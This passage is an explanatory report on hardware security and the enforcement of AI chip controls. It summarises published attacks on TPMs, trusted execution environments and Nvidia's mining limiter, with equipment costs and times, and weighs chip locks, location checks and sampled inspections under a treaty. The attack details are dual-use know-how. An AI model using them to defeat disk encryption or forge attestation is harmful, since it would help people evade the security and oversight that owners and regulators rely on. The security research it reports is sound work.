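### What the enclosure costs its owner

A box that destroys its keys when disturbed will sometimes do so by mistake. Vibration, electrical interference and brief changes in the power supply can look like an attack to its sensors. Making the sensors less sensitive reduces these false alarms but makes a real attack easier to miss.

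Temperature causes the most trouble. An aircraft's hold can get as cold as −40°C, so a module that erases itself when frozen can't reliably travel by air. Anderson's group bought modules on eBay that didn't work when they arrived. Military equipment has to survive temperatures from −55°C to +155°C, which makes it hard to treat cold as a sign of tampering.

Maintaining the modules also put their keys at risk. In early ones, opening the lid to change the batteries erased the keys, and two or three senior staff then had to reload separate parts of the master key. Many found this tiresome and gave all the parts to the maintenance engineer. One dishonest engineer had staff type the parts into a laptop that recorded every keystroke. By about 2000 the better modules kept the batteries outside the protected core, so an engineer could replace them without erasing the keys.

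### Reading and resetting a TPM

A TPM (trusted platform module) is a much cheaper security chip that comes with most computers. A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the circuit board, which makes it the widely used device most similar to an external module for locking a processor.

Its most common job is to protect the key to an encrypted disk. As the computer starts, each piece of software sends the TPM a fingerprint of the next piece before running it. The TPM adds each fingerprint to a running record:

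```
new record = hash(old record, fingerprint of the next piece)
```

Software can add to the record but can't remove anything, and only resetting the TPM clears it. By default, BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, has the TPM release the disk key only if the record matches a normal start. The owner doesn't have to type anything, and a thief who starts the computer with different software doesn't get the key.

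The simplest attack is to let the computer start normally and read the key from the wires as the TPM sends it to the processor. Huang used the same approach on the first Xbox. NVISO's *wake up and smell the bitlocker keys* (2024) demonstrates this on an ordinary Dell business laptop, chosen because most corporate laptops with a discrete TPM used the chip in much the same way. *Understanding TPM Sniffing Attacks* quotes a security firm, the Dolos Group, that read the key from a client's laptop and used the decrypted disk to get into the company's network. The firm said a prepared attacker could do all of this in under 30 minutes without soldering.

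Newer TPMs can encrypt these messages, but the feature is optional, and Harrison and colleagues cite a finding that almost no TPM software used it as of 2018. Encryption also doesn't stop a second attack, which researchers first found in 2004. *Not Discrete Enough* (Werling, Zahin and Seifert, 2025) demonstrates that attack on a modern laptop and a desktop.

They started each computer with their own copy of Linux, so the TPM's record was wrong and it would not release the key. Then they reset the TPM while the processor kept running. On the laptop they briefly grounded a reset line, and on the desktop they interrupted the TPM's power. The record was now empty, and their software sent the TPM the fingerprints of a normal Windows start:

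| | What the TPM receives | Disk key |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal start** | Firmware, Windows | Released |
| **Attacker's start** | Firmware, Linux | Withheld |
| **After resetting only the TPM** | Copies of the fingerprints for firmware and Windows | Released |

The attack took less than ten minutes on each machine. It needed only a few wires, which cost at most $5, while equipment for reading the key from the bus cost from about $10 to $1,499. Encrypting the bus does not stop the attack, because the attacker's software can set up its own encrypted connection.

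The TPM can't observe what the processor is running, so it relies on what the processor sends. Harrison and colleagues argue that the real mistake is that a TPM doesn't check where the first fingerprints after a reset come from. It could require proof that they come from a genuine processor, but the processor would then need its own protected key, which again puts part of the lock inside the host.

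A reset can also deceive a remote inspector. To learn what software a computer is running, an inspector can ask for its TPM's record, signed with the TPM's private key. *TPMSpy* (2026) explains that an attacker who resets the TPM and supplies false fingerprints can avoid detection, because the TPM puts a genuine signature on the false record.

### TPMs inside the processor

AMD and Intel also build TPMs into their processors, as software that runs on a small security processor. The disk key then never crosses the circuit board when it leaves the TPM, and an attacker can't easily reset the TPM alone.

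In *faulTPM*, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) broke AMD's TPM with a voltage glitch. AMD processors control their own supply voltage by sending messages to a regulator on the board. The researchers injected their own messages to lower the voltage briefly just as the security processor was checking a cryptographic key. The security processor accepted a false key and ran their software, which gave them a secret unique to that chip. They could use this secret to decrypt everything the TPM had stored.

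The parts cost about $195, more than half of it for spring-loaded probes that made soldering unnecessary. With practice, the researchers needed two to three hours to attack a new computer. AMD couldn't easily fix the problem in processors it had already sold. An earlier attack had used small timing differences to learn keys from an Intel built-in TPM and a discrete one, but firmware updates fixed that problem.

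The glitch did more damage than the attacks on discrete TPMs, which a PIN largely prevents. A TPM normally limits wrong guesses, for example to one every ten minutes after the first 32. Once the researchers had the TPM's contents, that limit no longer applied. BitLocker's own protection still slowed guessing to about 1,000 PINs a second on a graphics card, but at that speed trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs takes about ten seconds.

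Jacob and colleagues therefore preferred a discrete TPM for people who use a PIN, and a built-in one for people who don't. Two years later, Zahin and two members of that team, Werling and Seifert, argued that built-in TPMs were better in general because attackers had fewer ways to reach them. Werling, Prein and colleagues then found another weakness in built-in TPMs (*Hello Again*, 2026).

A built-in TPM has no permanent memory of its own, so it stores its data, including the number of wrong guesses, in a flash chip on the circuit board. The data is encrypted and signed, so an attacker can't read or change it, but can save a copy, use up the allowed guesses, and then restore the copy to reset the count. Skorobogatov had already used the same method in 2016 on the model of iPhone that the FBI said it couldn't unlock.

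Some newer flash chips have a counter that can only go up. The TPM's data includes the expected count, which the processor compares with the counter, so an old copy of the data should no longer match. AMD's processors sent the command to raise the counter but never checked that it had gone up. The researchers put an interposer on the wires that blocked the command and replied that it had succeeded. The counter stayed where it was, so the old copy still matched.

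Intel's processors did check the flash chip's counter, and the chip signed its answer. But the researchers used a voltage glitch to extract the signing key from flash chips made by Winbond, the largest maker. Intel's processors used the same starting value for this key every time, so one successful glitch let the researchers forge every later answer. On two AMD desktops whose flash chips had no such counter, they could restore the old copy without an interposer.

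Trying every four-digit Windows PIN on an AMD laptop would take 40 hours at the measured speed, compared with 69 days under Microsoft's documented limit. For a six-digit BitLocker PIN on an Intel laptop, the time fell from 19 years to 20 days. The interposer's microcontroller costs about $5.

| | Attack | Equipment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discrete TPM** | Read the disk key from the wires | From about $10 | Under 30 minutes |
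| **Discrete TPM** | Reset it separately and replay a normal start | At most $5 | Under 10 minutes |
| **Built-in TPM (AMD)** | Glitch the processor and extract its secret | About $195 | 2 to 3 hours |
| **Built-in TPM (AMD and Intel)** | Restore old data to get more guesses | Interposer with a $5 microcontroller | Up to 40 hours for a four-digit PIN |

The last attack succeeded because these TPMs were only partly inside the processor. They kept their secrets and did their calculations on the die, but they stored their record of past events on the board, where an interposer could reach it. Any lock that has to count something, such as guesses or days, needs a safe place to store the count.

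When the study appeared in November 2026, none of the companies had committed to fixing the underlying flaws, although Microsoft planned to recommend PINs of at least six digits. Werling and colleagues think AMD could solve its problem with a firmware update that checks the counter, while Winbond would have to redesign its chip. They suggest that Intel return to an older method that didn't rely on the flash chip and had withstood their simpler attempts to restore old data.

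Pairing the flash chip with the processor also made the computers harder to repair. During the research, a faulty power supply destroyed the flash chip in a laptop from Framework, a company known for products that are easy to fix. A new flash chip wouldn't work, because the processor accepted only the key it shared with the old one. Framework said the only repair it offered was replacing the whole main board.

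## How does an AI chip under a treaty differ from these devices?

Nvidia has already tried to stop customers from using its processors for one particular job, though on gaming cards rather than data-centre chips. In early 2021, gamers struggled to buy graphics cards because other people wanted them for mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that then paid people to run a memory-heavy calculation over and over. Nvidia planned to sell miners a separate product, so it built a mining limiter into a new gaming card, the GeForce RTX 3060.

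### The mining limiter

The card's driver, the software a computer uses to control the card, looked for the pattern of Ethereum mining and roughly halved the mining speed when it found it. Games ran at full speed. Owners couldn't just edit out the check, as dongle users could. Nvidia said that the driver, the card's firmware and the chip itself performed a "secure handshake" that prevented anyone from removing the limiter.

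The limiter lasted less than three weeks after the card went on sale in late February 2021. In mid-March, Nvidia released a test driver for developers that still contained code meant for internal use, and on some computers this code switched the limiter off. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it, and the handshake accepted it because it was a genuine Nvidia driver. A signature shows who made a piece of software, but not whether the maker meant to release it. Nvidia responded by selling revised cards that didn't work with the leaked driver.

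Miners got around the limiter on later cards without altering any signed software, by changing the behaviour that the limiter used to detect mining. By August 2021 one mining program reached about 70% of full speed without setting off the limiter, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released a program that reached full speed. A few months earlier, the hacking group Lapsus$ had broken into Nvidia's network, demanded that the company remove the limiter, and offered to sell a way around it. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, so the limiter no longer mattered much.

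Nvidia had a fairly easy version of the problem, because it only had to recognize one well-known algorithm. A treaty that banned large training runs but allowed other uses of AI chips would require the chip to distinguish between jobs that use much the same arithmetic. Developers also keep changing how they train models.

Licensing a fixed amount of work, as Petrie's off-switch does, avoids this difficulty. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that a meter on the chip could count arithmetic operations, transfers to memory, energy or clock cycles. Clock cycles are easy to count, and a chip can't calculate anything without using them, however its owner disguises the job. But the count doesn't show whether the chip is forecasting the weather or designing a weapon, so whoever issues the licences has to find out what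 it is doing in some other way.

### False reports from genuine servers

One way to find out what a server is running is to have the server report it. Many server processors have a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The processor encrypts the TEE's data before sending it to main memory. It can also sign a report of the software inside the TEE, a process called attestation. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs (the processors that do most AI work) have a similar mode and also sign reports. A treaty inspector could in principle check these reports remotely.

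In October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on this arrangement, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three used an interposer between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM's interposer cost about $50, and the equipment for each of the other two attacks cost less than $1,000. WireTap worked on an older type of memory, but TEE.fail worked on DDR5, which current servers use.

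The researchers behind TEE.fail, mostly at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, didn't break the encryption itself. They used the fact that it was deterministic, which means that the same value stored at the same address always looked the same in encrypted form. With invented values:

```
processor writes:      7     3     7     7
interposer records:    k9    x2    k9    k9
```

Someone watching the wires can't read an encrypted value, but can see when it repeats. By watching for repeats while the processor was signing, the researchers worked out its secret attestation key, which let them sign any report they liked. Intel's first TEEs had stronger memory protection, but it covered only a small amount of memory. Intel gave up some of that protection so that TEEs could use the far larger memories of servers.

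The researchers did not need to extract a key from an Nvidia GPU, and didn't, because nothing in the GPU's genuine report tied it to a particular server. An attacker could forge the processor's report and pass on a GPU report from a different machine, much as car thieves relay the reply of a fob that is somewhere else. Whoever checked the two reports would wrongly conclude that the job was running on protected hardware.

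Nvidia could tie the two reports together, and processor makers could bring back the stronger memory protection, though it would make their processors somewhat slower. But Intel and AMD responded that their TEEs were never meant to resist someone with physical access to the memory. That is reasonable for a cloud company protecting its customers from hackers, but the owner of a chip under a treaty has physical access at all times.

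### A state instead of a hobbyist

O'Gara and colleagues use a three-level scale from an earlier study to describe attackers. In a "minimally adversarial" situation, attackers spend little and are very afraid of discovery. In a "covertly adversarial" one, they spend a lot but still want to stay hidden, and in an "openly adversarial" one, they spend a lot and don't care who finds out. A company that wants to save on licence fees fits the minimally adversarial level, while a government that has decided to leave a treaty fits the openly adversarial one.

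Microsoft tried to make unlocking an Xbox One cost more than about $600. A data-centre AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. At $30,000 per chip, the same reasoning implies a target fifty times higher. Even that may be too low, because a state might value the military or economic advantage from the chips far above their price.

A state would also have no reason to sell or reveal its method. We know how most of the older locks failed because the attackers published their work or sold a product. HP could examine a rival cartridge chip and write an update to block it, and broadcasters could study the pirates' cards. The authority behind an AI chip lock might never learn that the lock needed fixing. A state that keeps its method secret can also use a clumsier one. Modchip sellers needed something that customers could install at home, but a state can have trained technicians do the work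 in a laboratory and throw away the chips they ruin.

Legal action helped protect pay-TV and business software, but courts cannot impose criminal penalties on a government that breaks a treaty. Other governments would have to respond with sanctions or harsher measures, and they would first have to agree that a violation had happened.

### Protecting a chip that runs hot

The IBM 4758 resisted some very capable attackers, but existing protections, including the kind of box it used, have had little testing on AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues point out that much of the research on hardware security concerns smartcards and other small, low-power chips. AI chips draw hundreds of watts, run at billions of cycles per second, and combine several pieces of silicon in one package. O'Gara and colleagues expect that adapting existing protections to such chips may take substantial work.

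Heat is the most obvious obstacle to sealing an AI chip in a tamper-detecting enclosure. An Nvidia H100 can use about 700 watts, and nearly all of that has to leave the enclosure as heat. A membrane around the whole device, like the IBM 4758's, would trap the heat, so the designer needs a metal plate or coolant pipes that pass through the protected boundary without giving an attacker a way in.

Supplying power to an enclosed chip is also difficult. At roughly 0.8 volts, a 700-watt chip draws almost 900 amps, so the voltage regulators have to be very close to it. If they are outside the enclosure, the owner controls the chip's supply voltage and can use it for glitch attacks. If they are inside, the enclosure has to be larger and remove their heat too. The chip also has to exchange enormous amounts of data with neighbouring chips, whereas a bank's security module mostly handles short messages.

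False alarms would be a bigger problem than they are for a bank, because a data centre has so many chips. If each chip had one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. This would be a nuisance if each alarm only interrupted a training run, but destroying a $30,000 chip each time would cost $30 million a year.

Some of the responses to tampering that O'Gara and colleagues list are meant to be permanent. The enclosure could blow fuses, release acid onto the silicon, or ignite a thin layer of nanothermite, a powder that burns hot enough to ruin the circuits. Milder options include erasing the key that the chip needs to start. Whichever response is used, maintenance becomes harder because technicians can't open the enclosure to replace a failed part.

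Most of these responses also need electricity. An attacker could wait until the chip was unplugged, or intercept it on the way to the data centre, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest batteries or a continuous power supply during shipping. Alternatively, the chip can calculate its key from the enclosure itself. No two enclosures are exactly alike, and sensors can turn the small electrical differences between them into a number. If someone cuts a hole, the measurements change and the chip can no longer calculate the key, even if the power was off at the time. This approach needs no battery, but the measurements must stay the same through years of heating and cooling.

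The licences also need protected storage. In the version O'Gara and colleagues describe, each licence names one chip and has a higher number than the last, and the chip rejects any licence numbered lower than the latest one it used. The chip therefore has to keep that latest number when the power is off. If it stored the number on the circuit board, as built-in TPMs do with their count of wrong PIN guesses, an attacker might restore an old copy of the number and reuse a licence.

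### Illustration: the cost of unlocking 10,000 chips

A pirate benefits fully from unlocking a single console, but a state that wants to train a leading AI model needs thousands of chips, so the cost of unlocking each one matters much more. To use invented figures, suppose a laboratory spends $50 million learning to defeat a lock. Applying the method might then cost $100 per chip if all the chips share a secret, but $20,000 per chip if each has its own secret and technicians must open the chip to reach it.

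| | Cost per chip, 10,000 chips | Total | Compared with a $30,000 chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared secret** | $50 million / 10,000 + $100 = $5,100 | $51 million | 17% |
| **Separate secrets** | $50 million / 10,000 + $20,000 = $25,000 | $250 million | 83% |

With 100,000 chips, the cost per chip falls to $600 if they share a secret, but only to $20,500 if each has its own. A smuggler seeking a profit would probably give up on the chips with separate secrets. Petrie's billion-dollar secret project could afford either cost.

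Unlocking the chips might not take a state very long. Jacob and colleagues needed about 2.5 hours to defeat AMD's TPM. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take 25,000 hours, or about three months for 50 technicians working full time. Factories can already modify hardware on this scale. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt gaming cards for use in AI data centres.

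Losing chips may hurt a state attacker more than higher costs would. If one attempt in three triggers the enclosure's response and destroys the chip, a state that starts with 10,000 chips ends up with about 6,700. It can afford the $100 million that the lost chips would have cost, but it may be unable to replace them under a treaty that restricts sales.

### Fewer devices in known places

Console makers had to protect tens of millions of devices in private homes. Fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2023 were high-end AI chips, according to a figure that O'Gara and colleagues cite. The largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of high-end AI chips in one place, and buildings that use that much electricity are hard to hide.

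Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips, compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's records, and take some chips away to examine. Printer makers could not regularly inspect their customers' cartridges.

AI chips are also expensive enough for their makers to spend more on security. Carmakers were slow to adopt a stronger immobilizer chip that cost at most a dollar more. O'Gara and colleagues think the extra security features may add only a small percentage to the price of a leading AI chip, though research and testing would cost money too. A manufacturer can afford to give each chip its own key.

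AI chips also go out of date quickly. O'Gara and colleagues assume a working life of around three years, with a new generation about every two. Gaasedelen needed two years to break the Xbox One. If an attack on an AI chip took as long, the attacker might have only a year to use it, provided the next generation fixed the flaw. Using several different designs at once would further limit what one attack could unlock. But a treaty that restricted the production of new chips could easily remove the advantage of a short working life, because owners would keep old chips much longer and attackers would have more time.

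The most helpful difference is probably that a treaty can sometimes work even after the lock is broken. A publisher loses a sale when someone copies a game, whether or not anyone notices. But if other governments discover within weeks that a country has altered its chips, they may be able to respond before it has trained anything dangerous. The time they have depends on how many chips the country has and how close it already was to training a dangerous model, so detection helps less as models become easier to train.

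### Illustration: inspecting 100 chips

Suppose a data centre has altered 1% of its chips, and inspectors can always recognize an altered chip when they examine it. They pick 100 at random. Each has a 99% chance of being unaltered, so the chance that all 100 are unaltered is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The inspectors therefore find at least one altered chip about 63% of the time. The size of the data centre makes almost no difference, so 100 chips tell them about as much in a building with 100,000 as in one with 10,000. The other assumptions matter a great deal:

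| | 100 chips inspected | 300 chips inspected |
|---|---|---|
| **1% altered, always recognized** | 63% | 95% |
| **1% altered, recognized half the time** | 39% | 78% |
| **0.1% altered, always recognized** | 10% | 26% |

Repeated visits quickly raise the chance of detection. In the first case, four separate samples of 100 chips would find an altered chip about 98% of the time, if the alterations stayed in place. Tampering is hardest to detect when few chips are altered, but that case is often the least worrying, because 0.1% of 100,000 chips is only 100.

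The assumption that inspectors can recognize an altered chip may be the weakest. A hole in an enclosure stays there, but someone who uses an interposer to copy a server's attestation key can then remove the interposer, and an inspector who opens the server a week later may find nothing wrong. Glitch attacks can also leave no trace. For inspectors to detect such attacks, the enclosure or the board would have to record the intrusion in a way that the owner couldn't undo.

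The sample also has to be random, and the owner must not have time to prepare. Rehman (2026) objects in a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, that the pending US bill allows "periodic" on-site audits without requiring surprise visits. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the altered chips elsewhere beforehand.

Inspectors can only sample chips that are on their list. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a smuggling network that used falsified shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. At $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips. US authorities had dismantled the network by December 2025. The locks on smuggled chips have to work without the help of inspections, because inspectors don't know where the chips are.

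### Objections to an off-switch

Nvidia has opposed building disabling functions into its chips. In an August 2025 blog post, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He accepted software tools that monitor a device or help find it, as long as the owner knows about them and agrees.

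Nvidia also had a commercial reason to say this, because foreign customers may buy other companies' chips if they believe the US government can switch off Nvidia's. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

Reber's post mentions the Clipper chip, and O'Gara and colleagues also discuss it. The US National Security Agency designed this encryption chip for telephones in the 1990s so that government agencies with the proper authority could listen in. People objected to the surveillance, the design had weaknesses, and few used it. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found that users could keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. The chip used a code of only 16 bits to check the data that agencies needed to listen in, so a user could try up to 65,536 false values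 until one passed.

The comparison is fair in one respect, since a flaw in a compulsory security part affects everyone who has to use it. It applies less to AI proposals that publish the design and require several parties to approve each licence, as Petrie suggests, because then no single government could stop a rival's chips. Such a system would still have to issue licences reliably. HP's updates once made some printers reject HP's own cartridges, and a similar mistake could stop AI systems at hospitals and power companies on the same day. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that an agency with the power to disable chips would attract attackers and could misuse that power.

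The wider industry has questioned whether even tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

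### Where things stood in December 2026

Nvidia has since accepted more tracking. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require cloud providers outside the US that rent out its GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025, and by the time of the announcement it already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. The company also said it would keep visiting customers after delivery to check that the chips were where they should be. The announcement came a day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face questions in Congress about reports that Nvidia's most advanced chips had reached China. Bloomberg described the change as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*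 (Stanciuc, 2026).

Fleet Intelligence helps establish where a chip is, but the announcement described no way to disable it. The Chip Security Act has a similar aim. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The bill's definition of that term, quoted by Rehman, covers hardware, firmware, software and physical measures, as well as on-site audits, so an exporter might comply without adding any new circuit to the chip.

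The strictest option is to check the chip's location by timing a signal. A server sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives after 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area. An owner can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip seem farther away, and a regulator can treat an unexplained delay as suspicious. Speeding up the reply is harder, although O'Gara and colleagues note that a private line can be faster than the ordinary internet and so mislead a server that expects normal delays.

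This check doesn't have the weakness of keyless cars, which accept a relayed reply from a distant fob. But it only locates the device that holds the key. If the owner can extract the key from the chip and load it into another device, that device can answer from an approved building while the chip runs elsewhere.

In early December Congress was close to deciding whether to add chip measures to the annual defence bill. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill and a Senate committee had passed another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report relayed by Political Wire (2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was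 the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Chip Security Act is presumably one of them, since it was among the three under consideration in November, but Congress had not yet released the final text. The main measure would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, but would not restrict what a chip can do.

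These are American export controls and are not part of a treaty. In July, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China would have to accept a lock under an international agreement, and probably help design it, so that neither side suspected the other of adding a hidden switch.

Few working examples of such a lock exist. Intel On Demand already makes customers buy licences to unlock some functions of Intel's server processors, which shows that licensing a chip's features is practical. But those customers are businesses that Intel can sue. In 2026, Ansari judged that off-switches built to resist a state did not yet have working prototypes.

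Foster plans to go further in the new year with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, checked before the chip could connect. This would be much closer to the licensing in the CNAS proposal. If the chip ran normally without a connection, a smuggler could use it by keeping it offline. If it stopped until it received a valid licence, the smuggler would have to break the lock.
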